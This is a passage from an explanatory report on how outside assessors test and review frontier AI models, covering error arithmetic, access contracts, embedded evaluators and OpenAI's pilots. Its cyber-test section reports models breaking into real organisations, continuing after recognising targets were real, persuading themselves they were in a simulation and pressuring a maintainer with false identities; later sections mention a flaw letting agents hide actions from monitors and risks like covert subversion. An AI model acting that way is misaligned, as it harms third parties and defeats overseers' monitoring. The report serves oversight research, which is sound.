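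| Outside check | Design errors left | Execution errors left | Wrong findings left per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Review | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Outside test | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Both, if independent | 1.2 | 3 | 4.2 |

The outside test does slightly better than the review here, and using both does clearly better than either. But if eight of the ten errors are in the design, the review does better than the outside test. It leaves 3.2 design errors and 2 execution errors, 5.2 in total, while the outside test still leaves 6.

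More generally, if *d* is the share of errors that are in the design, a review leaves

10 × (1 − 0.6*d*)

wrong findings, and the outside test leaves 6 whatever *d* is. The two are equal when *d* is two-thirds. With these catch rates, a developer that can afford only one check should choose a review if it believes that more than two-thirds of its errors are in the design. This is most likely when the test is new and nobody has established what it measures. For a well-established test that the developer is running on new software, execution errors are probably more common, and an outside test is the better choice.

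In the original example, a second review would reduce the total only from 7 to 5.8, and no number of reviews could bring it below 5, because reviewers never find the execution errors. A second outside test, by a team whose mistakes are unrelated to the first team's, would reduce the total from 6 to 3.6. Two outside tests are therefore better than one review and one test, though presumably more expensive.

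The figure of 4.2 assumes that the outside team is no more likely to catch design errors the reviewers caught than ones they missed. In practice, some design errors are obvious to everybody. If the outside team caught only design errors that the reviewers had already found, the two checks together would leave 5 wrong findings.

The results also depend on the outside team's access. If the team has too little time or a poor harness and catches only 25% of errors, 7.5 wrong findings remain, more than after the review. A developer that restricts outside testers can therefore make review look like the better option. The example ignores false alarms and optimistically assumes that the developer corrects every error outsiders find.

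### Cost, speed and what each form can find

| | Open-ended testing | Review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | High if the team has to build new tests | Mostly the reviewers' time |
| Time | Days with existing tests, months with new ones | Weeks to months |
| Expertise | Elicitation, engineering and the field at risk | Test design, statistics and the field at risk |
| New findings | Unexpected abilities and behaviour | Gaps in the tests or the argument |
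| Comparability | Good between models that take the same tests | Poor between developers with different tests |
| Security | Outsiders use the model, often with fewer safeguards | Outsiders hold confidential documents |

A review can take longer than testing. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to return its results, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and runs at least thousands of simulations in that time. METR's first review of Anthropic's sabotage argument took about two months. A review can take much less work if the reviewers use only the developer's report, as Jurkovic and colleagues did with Anthropic's, but then they have little to check the report against. Testing is quick when the tests already exist, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that it takes far more time and money when a team has to develop new techniques.

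A quick test leaves little time to check the test itself. If Irregular spent a day confirming that its environment was sealed, that would use a third to a half of its usual schedule.

Outside testing also makes it easier to compare models from different companies. AISI tested seven models on the same two cyber ranges in July 2026. A reviewer reading seven companies' own reports could not compare the models nearly as well, because the companies use different tests and thresholds. The Forum warns, however, that outside testers also design their studies differently, so results from two testers may not be comparable either.

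Some questions are poorly suited to testing from outside. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it left out most of the risk that a model would sabotage its developer's work, explaining that a convincing assessment might require much deeper engagement with OpenAI. Reviewers who can read internal evidence are better placed to examine that risk. Assessors working inside the company could in principle both test and review, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the assessors have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

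Both forms create security risks because outside testers and reviewers become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case. Testing adds the risk that the model itself does damage, which is the main reason outside cyber tests came under scrutiny in summer 2026.

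### Cyber tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during one of its tests, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations in six of those runs. All six involved a test environment run by Irregular. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

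The most serious harm was to an organisation that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked in four runs. The model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered. Mythos 5 reasoned early that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

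The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and none of the affected organisations had detected the activity before Anthropic found it in July.

Other companies' models had also got out of Irregular's tests. Irregular says the later disclosures concern the same problem, a scenario in which an invented company's name turned out to match a real internet domain. OpenAI reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website in this way. Within days, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company, according to Capacity's *Three labs, one containment failure* (2026). The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records no damage.

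*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes how a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May and stopped each time it identified them as real. Google confirmed the incidents only in September, after a newspaper had reported them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had considered public disclosure unwarranted because the incidents did the companies no harm. Sabin also cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

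The incident at AISI had a different cause. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access so the models could download tools as a human attacker would. The testers had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

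These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, which makes the comparison between the models less reliable. AISI's overall rate of one run in 12 is not comparable with Anthropic's rate of about one in 23,500, because AISI left the internet open and counted any significant action outside the test, while Anthropic counted break-ins across a much wider set of runs.

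Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them by the end of August under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to:

- seal the environment off from the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model itself look for ways out first, under close human supervision
- confirm that the task can be solved, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it can't
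- state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the environment
- monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had tightened its control of internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could now resume most of its work. Google said Irregular had changed its testing processes. Irregular disabled the faulty scenario and is expanding its manual checks of model behaviour. However, a critic quoted by The Record objected that an outside reader could not verify anything in Irregular's account.

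On 16 October three American government agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise organisations to expect AI agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

The incidents make outside cyber testing more expensive, since safe testing now requires better isolation and constant monitoring. But they are not a good argument for replacing it with reviews or moving it in-house. OpenAI's own test led to the break-in at Hugging Face, so keeping the work inside the company does not remove the danger. The tests also revealed the clearest case AISI had seen of a model deceiving people in the real world without specific prompting, which reviewers would almost certainly not have predicted from the test documents.

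However, reviewing the outside tests before they began might have prevented some of the damage. A careful reviewer could have noticed that the prompts set no limits on where the models might look, or that nobody was monitoring the runs live. But only someone who tested the connection would have discovered that Irregular's environment was online. Outside testers make design and execution errors as developers do, so their work needs checking too. Anthropic and AISI both plan to have METR review their incidents.

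### Matching the check to the model

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to choose their mix of external testing based on how close the model is to a capability threshold, where they will deploy it, what expertise they have in-house and which risks concern them. If the model is far below a threshold, checking selected parts of the developer's own work may be enough. If it is near or above a threshold, the Forum recommends adding outside tests that use different methods.

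The invented example supports this advice. If the catch rates stay the same but only 1 finding in 100 is wrong, because the model is far from the threshold, a review leaves 0.7 wrong findings per 100 and an outside test leaves 0.6. That difference hardly justifies the cost of a new test. If 20 findings in 100 are wrong, because the model is close to the threshold, a review leaves 14, an outside test leaves 12, and both together leave 8.4.

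However, the developer usually estimates a model's distance from the threshold with the same tests that outsiders would be checking. If the harness is poor, the model may look further from the threshold than it is. So it makes sense for outsiders to rerun at least one important test with a larger budget, even when a review seems sufficient.

#### A small model far below the threshold

Suppose a developer wants to release a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested thoroughly, and the new model scores about half as well as the old one on every dangerous task. The right choice here is a review, together with an outside rerun of the test most relevant to the threshold. The reviewers should ask whether the developer put as much effort into eliciting the small model's best performance as it did for the large one. If the rerun gives a much higher score than the developer's,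 the model is closer to the threshold than it seemed, and open-ended testing becomes worthwhile.

#### An open-weight model just below the threshold

Another developer has a model that scores just below its biology threshold and plans to publish the weights. It should use both open-ended testing and review because, as with gpt-oss, it could not withdraw the model if the finding turned out to be wrong. Reviewers should examine the plan for worst-case fine-tuning before the training starts, when the developer can still easily act on their advice. An outside team should then test the fine-tuned model with its own questions, and ideally another team would try a different fine-tuning method on the developer's hardware.

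If all of them agree that the model is below the threshold, the developer still has to decide whether their agreement is enough. In the example, both checks together left 8.4 wrong findings in 100, which is a lot for an irreversible decision. The developer might reasonably wait until it can show a wider margin below the threshold.

#### A new ability with no established test

In the last case, a model has become good at directing automated laboratory equipment, and nobody has a test of how dangerous this is. An outside testing team would therefore have no proven tasks to run. OpenAI suggests methodology review for fields where outside evaluations may not yet exist, but reviewers would start from the developer's idea of the danger, which may be wrong.

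Expert probing is the better first step. The developer could ask people who run such laboratories to spend several hours each with a helpful-only model, using simulated equipment, and to record where the model gives help they could not easily get elsewhere. Their examples would show which steps a test has to cover. Reviewers could then check the test's design, and an outside team could run it or build a better one.

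One documented example of serious help would be enough to justify adding safeguards before the test is finished. If the experts find none, the developer should build the test anyway, because a few days of probing can easily miss a danger that appears only in certain kinds of work.

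## Access, publication and assessors inside the labs

For all three forms of assessment, the developer's contract with the assessors determines what they can see and publish. Readers of the finished report rarely see that contract, but OpenAI released excerpts from some of its contracts in November 2025, in the post that set out the three forms.

### What assessors agree to

Assessors who work with OpenAI sign a non-disclosure agreement, which allows the company to show them non-public information. They can publish only what OpenAI has reviewed and approved in writing. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and check the facts.

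The excerpts define confidential information to include OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models write, any work an assessor produces by using them, and the terms of the agreement. A model version counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the day the assessor proposes to publish.

If a team tests a helpful-only model before a launch and OpenAI then releases only the ordinary version, the team still needs permission to publish what it found, because the helpful-only model stays private. Capability tests usually require such a model, so OpenAI has the most control over some of the most informative results. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, and by then few people would still be using the model.

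METR went through this process with its post on gpt-oss. The draft post mentioned differences between the published fine-tuning paper and an earlier draft while discussing whether OpenAI had given clear criteria for its High threshold. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers the contents of drafts confidential. METR reports that this was the only material edit and that its conclusions stayed the same, as they had when OpenAI reviewed its report on GPT-5.

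This is believable, since the published post still criticises OpenAI for keeping its thresholds secret. But the edit concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed, and readers can't find out what changed. They know about the removal only because METR was able to mention it in a footnote.

If a developer must approve reports before publication, the published ones can mislead readers even if each is accurate. Suppose outsiders carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20 of them. The developer approves all 80 favourable reports but only 10 of the unfavourable ones. The public sees 90 reports, of which 11% describe a serious problem, compared with 20% of all the assessments. If the developer had announced all 100 assessments in advance, readers could at least have noticed that ten reports were missing.

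Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI has behaved like this, but a reader who knows only that the developer had to approve a report can't rule it out. An approved report is therefore good evidence for what it contains, but a lack of unfavorable reports is much weaker evidence that assessors found no problems.

### Payment and independence

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or through free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for their work at OpenAI, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing devices and temporary workspace.

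Fixed payment removes the most obvious incentive to reach a favourable conclusion, but an assessor may still soften a finding in the hope of another contract. Even an assessor who refuses all payment depends on the developer for access, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite its writers back. METR has admitted that it left out some unflattering claims partly to keep good relations with companies, which suggests that this pressure is real.

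Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A company could still favor assessors who tend to worry less, even if it paid them all a fixed fee.

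### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Over 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations have signed an open letter on what would make assessments inside companies credible, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some signatories work at METR, Transluce or SecureBio and so have a professional interest in better terms, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. The letter, dated 18 September 2026, has five conditions:

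- Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and don't make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the board without a filter. Companies can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety.
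- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and evaluators have funding that will survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties can stay off limits.

OpenAI's 2025 terms meet the condition on contingent payment but fall short on publication. They let OpenAI approve the whole report, which gives it much more power than a right to redact certain passages would.

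Even the letter's narrower right of redaction could let companies withhold a lot. For example, a company could plausibly claim a critical interest in intellectual property to redact the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on the pace of its research. The time limit would help only if the evidence came out while it still mattered.

The signatories want conditions like these to become standard and enforceable. They cite AEF-1, the Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as an example. Early users include METR (for its Frontier Risk Report), Transluce and SecureBio. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If enough assessors do the same, readers could compare the conditions behind different reports without piecing them together from footnotes.

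As of autumn 2026, no law required companies to allow outside assessment, so assessors had to negotiate most of these conditions. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but a company can do that and still show them very little. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its recent agreements as supporting the pledge.

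### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research argues that assessors need to work inside AI companies, with employee-level access, because some of the most severe risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment or poison the training of its successor.

Other risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether monitors cover every place the model runs and how staff respond to alarms. Two companies could use identical models and face very different risks, and no test of the model alone would reveal the difference.

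Apollo Research also points to evaluation awareness. Someone inside the company can look at what the model did during ordinary work, when there was less to suggest that it was being tested.

Anthropic compares embedded assessors to bank examiners, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it. Anthropic acknowledges the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, while an AI company can decide whether to let assessors in.

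Apollo hopes to do this kind of work itself, so its argument is partly a case for its own services. But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, have provided independent evidence for it. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. That flaw was in OpenAI's internal system, so testers with only the finished model could not have found it.

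The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they could publish much less than they learned. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier work, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers therefore can't assume that a subject missing from the summary raised no concerns. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

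Assessors also need time to use their access. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

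Apollo Research proposes organising such work around claims to make it manageable. The developer states what it believes about the safety of its models, and the assessors try to verify or disprove it. This gives the assessors a definite question and makes it harder for the developer to reinterpret the result later. But the assessors may overlook dangers that no claim covers.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

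Under the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, the six assessors from METR have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the assessors as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR keeps this team separate, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

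Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms seem to have taken some negotiation. NDTV cites earlier reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

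Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic worries that assessors could carry details of the architecture to other companies they work with. However, Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

This exception could matter because METR relied partly on architectural details when it judged in the Frontier Risk Report that monitors could catch current agents. If a later model could plan without writing down its reasoning, an assessor who hadn't seen the architecture might keep trusting the monitors for too long.

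Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, they carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. METR is at the highest level, which adds employee-like access.

SecureBio has the lowest level of access. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it broader access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Readers of a report by any of these organisations should first check the organisation's level of access, because SecureBio would need Anthropic's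 approval to publish a favourable review and METR would not.

Google took part in the Frontier Risk Report. The AI Evaluator Forum cites a post by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, among the calls from company leaders for embedded evaluators.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines the organisations' own descriptions with passages from OpenAI's announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

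| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI detect it? | How do models misbehave during training, and how well does OpenAI monitor them? | How well do OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What happens inside models during training? |
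| Length or scope | Four months | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of monitoring | Six weeks from early December | Training runs |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts from the run, monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts, safety case documents | Model internals, using Goodfire's platform |
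| Form | Independent evaluation, with some review | Independent evaluation | Methodology review, with some testing | Specialist help |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can run its own experiments to check the claim about strong tests, but it will have to rely heavily on OpenAI's records for the claims about training incentives and internal use, which makes part of the work closer to a holistic review. It plans one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

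METR's alignment assessment is an independent evaluation because, although OpenAI chose the training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within it. METR and OpenAI have only preliminarily agreed to the monitoring assessment, which follows an earlier exercise in which METR stress-tested OpenAI's monitors. If METR tries to defeat the monitors again, that will be an independent evaluation of a safeguard.

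Besides reviewing OpenAI's evaluations, Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on the available models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow this pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment based on broader and deeper access.

Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, fits none of the three forms. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, and the work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not count as an independent check on the company.

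None of the four pilots is an example of expert probing. This makes sense because the pilots concern what models do during training, and few outside professionals have relevant experience.

### How the terms limit the reports

The terms that Apollo and Transluce have described can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
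| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Limits on access | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can withhold more for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Agreed material; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
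| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about redactions | Can challenge them publicly | Can explain how they affect its conclusions | Can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The details of Apollo's access come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Mother Jones is the source for the details of Transluce's contact with staff.

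OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may find this hard to enforce, because an unfavourable fact about a training run is often also confidential. Apollo's best protection is what it calls meta-transparency, the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer told an assessor that OpenAI's monitoring had failed for a week in October, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and the records fell outside the agreed period, Apollo could not report the failure. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

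The rule has a legitimate purpose, since an employee can be mistaken and a published rumour could do unfair harm. But a refused confirmation in Apollo's reports is a reason to be less confident in the claim it affects.

Transluce has editorial control over its report and will have access to at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish results about such models. If OpenAI's evaluations work well on its released models but fail to detect deception in the newest internal one, the public report could accurately describe the good results but would have to leave out the most worrying finding. A favourable report will therefore be evidence only about OpenAI's tests of released models.

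The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to the committee. This lets a group other than OpenAI's management act on findings the public can't see, though outsiders can't check whether it does.

Transluce will also publish which additional access it requested, whether OpenAI approved it, and how this affected its conclusions. A list of refusals would help readers distinguish areas where the assessors found nothing from areas they could not examine.

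### The dispute over "employee-like access"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". When OpenAI announced the pilots, critics immediately complained that it had not kept this promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also pointed out that none of them could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

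Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. In October METR had written that assessors should ideally have access to code, including training code, and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine concluded that the investigation was not truly independent because so many decisions were left to OpenAI. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the footnote and the terms support much of its argument.

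OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims.

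The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots fall short, but he is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors and valuable questions without being forced to. OpenAI could still keep the promise in a later phase.

The gap matters more for some questions than for others. Transluce can learn a lot about the quality of an evaluation from its design and transcripts, without reading staff messages. Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is much harder to assess this way. An engineer may have noticed odd behaviour and mentioned it to a colleague without filing a report, and an assessor who can't read Slack or talk freely to staff would probably never hear about it.

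### The October dismissals

Assessors also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details of what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

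Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three fired researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the dismissals would discourage others from speaking openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors in.

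OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI's research leaders described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter covered, in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no more specific reason.

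Outsiders can't settle this with the public evidence. Employers often keep such matters private, so OpenAI may have good grounds that it can't discuss. But the three may be right that its explanation was a pretext. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. METR was among the four organisations OpenAI announced five weeks later, although with a smaller assessment than it had proposed.

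The dismissals could make assessments less informative whichever account is true. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with an assessor are safe, so the cautious response is to say less. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, written before the dismissals, calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation but doesn't list the same protection for employees who talk to them.

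OpenAI's list of authorised staff may help a little, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk. It would help more if OpenAI wrote down what they can share and promised not to punish anyone who follows those rules. An employee who knows about a problem but isn't on the list still has a strong reason to keep quiet.
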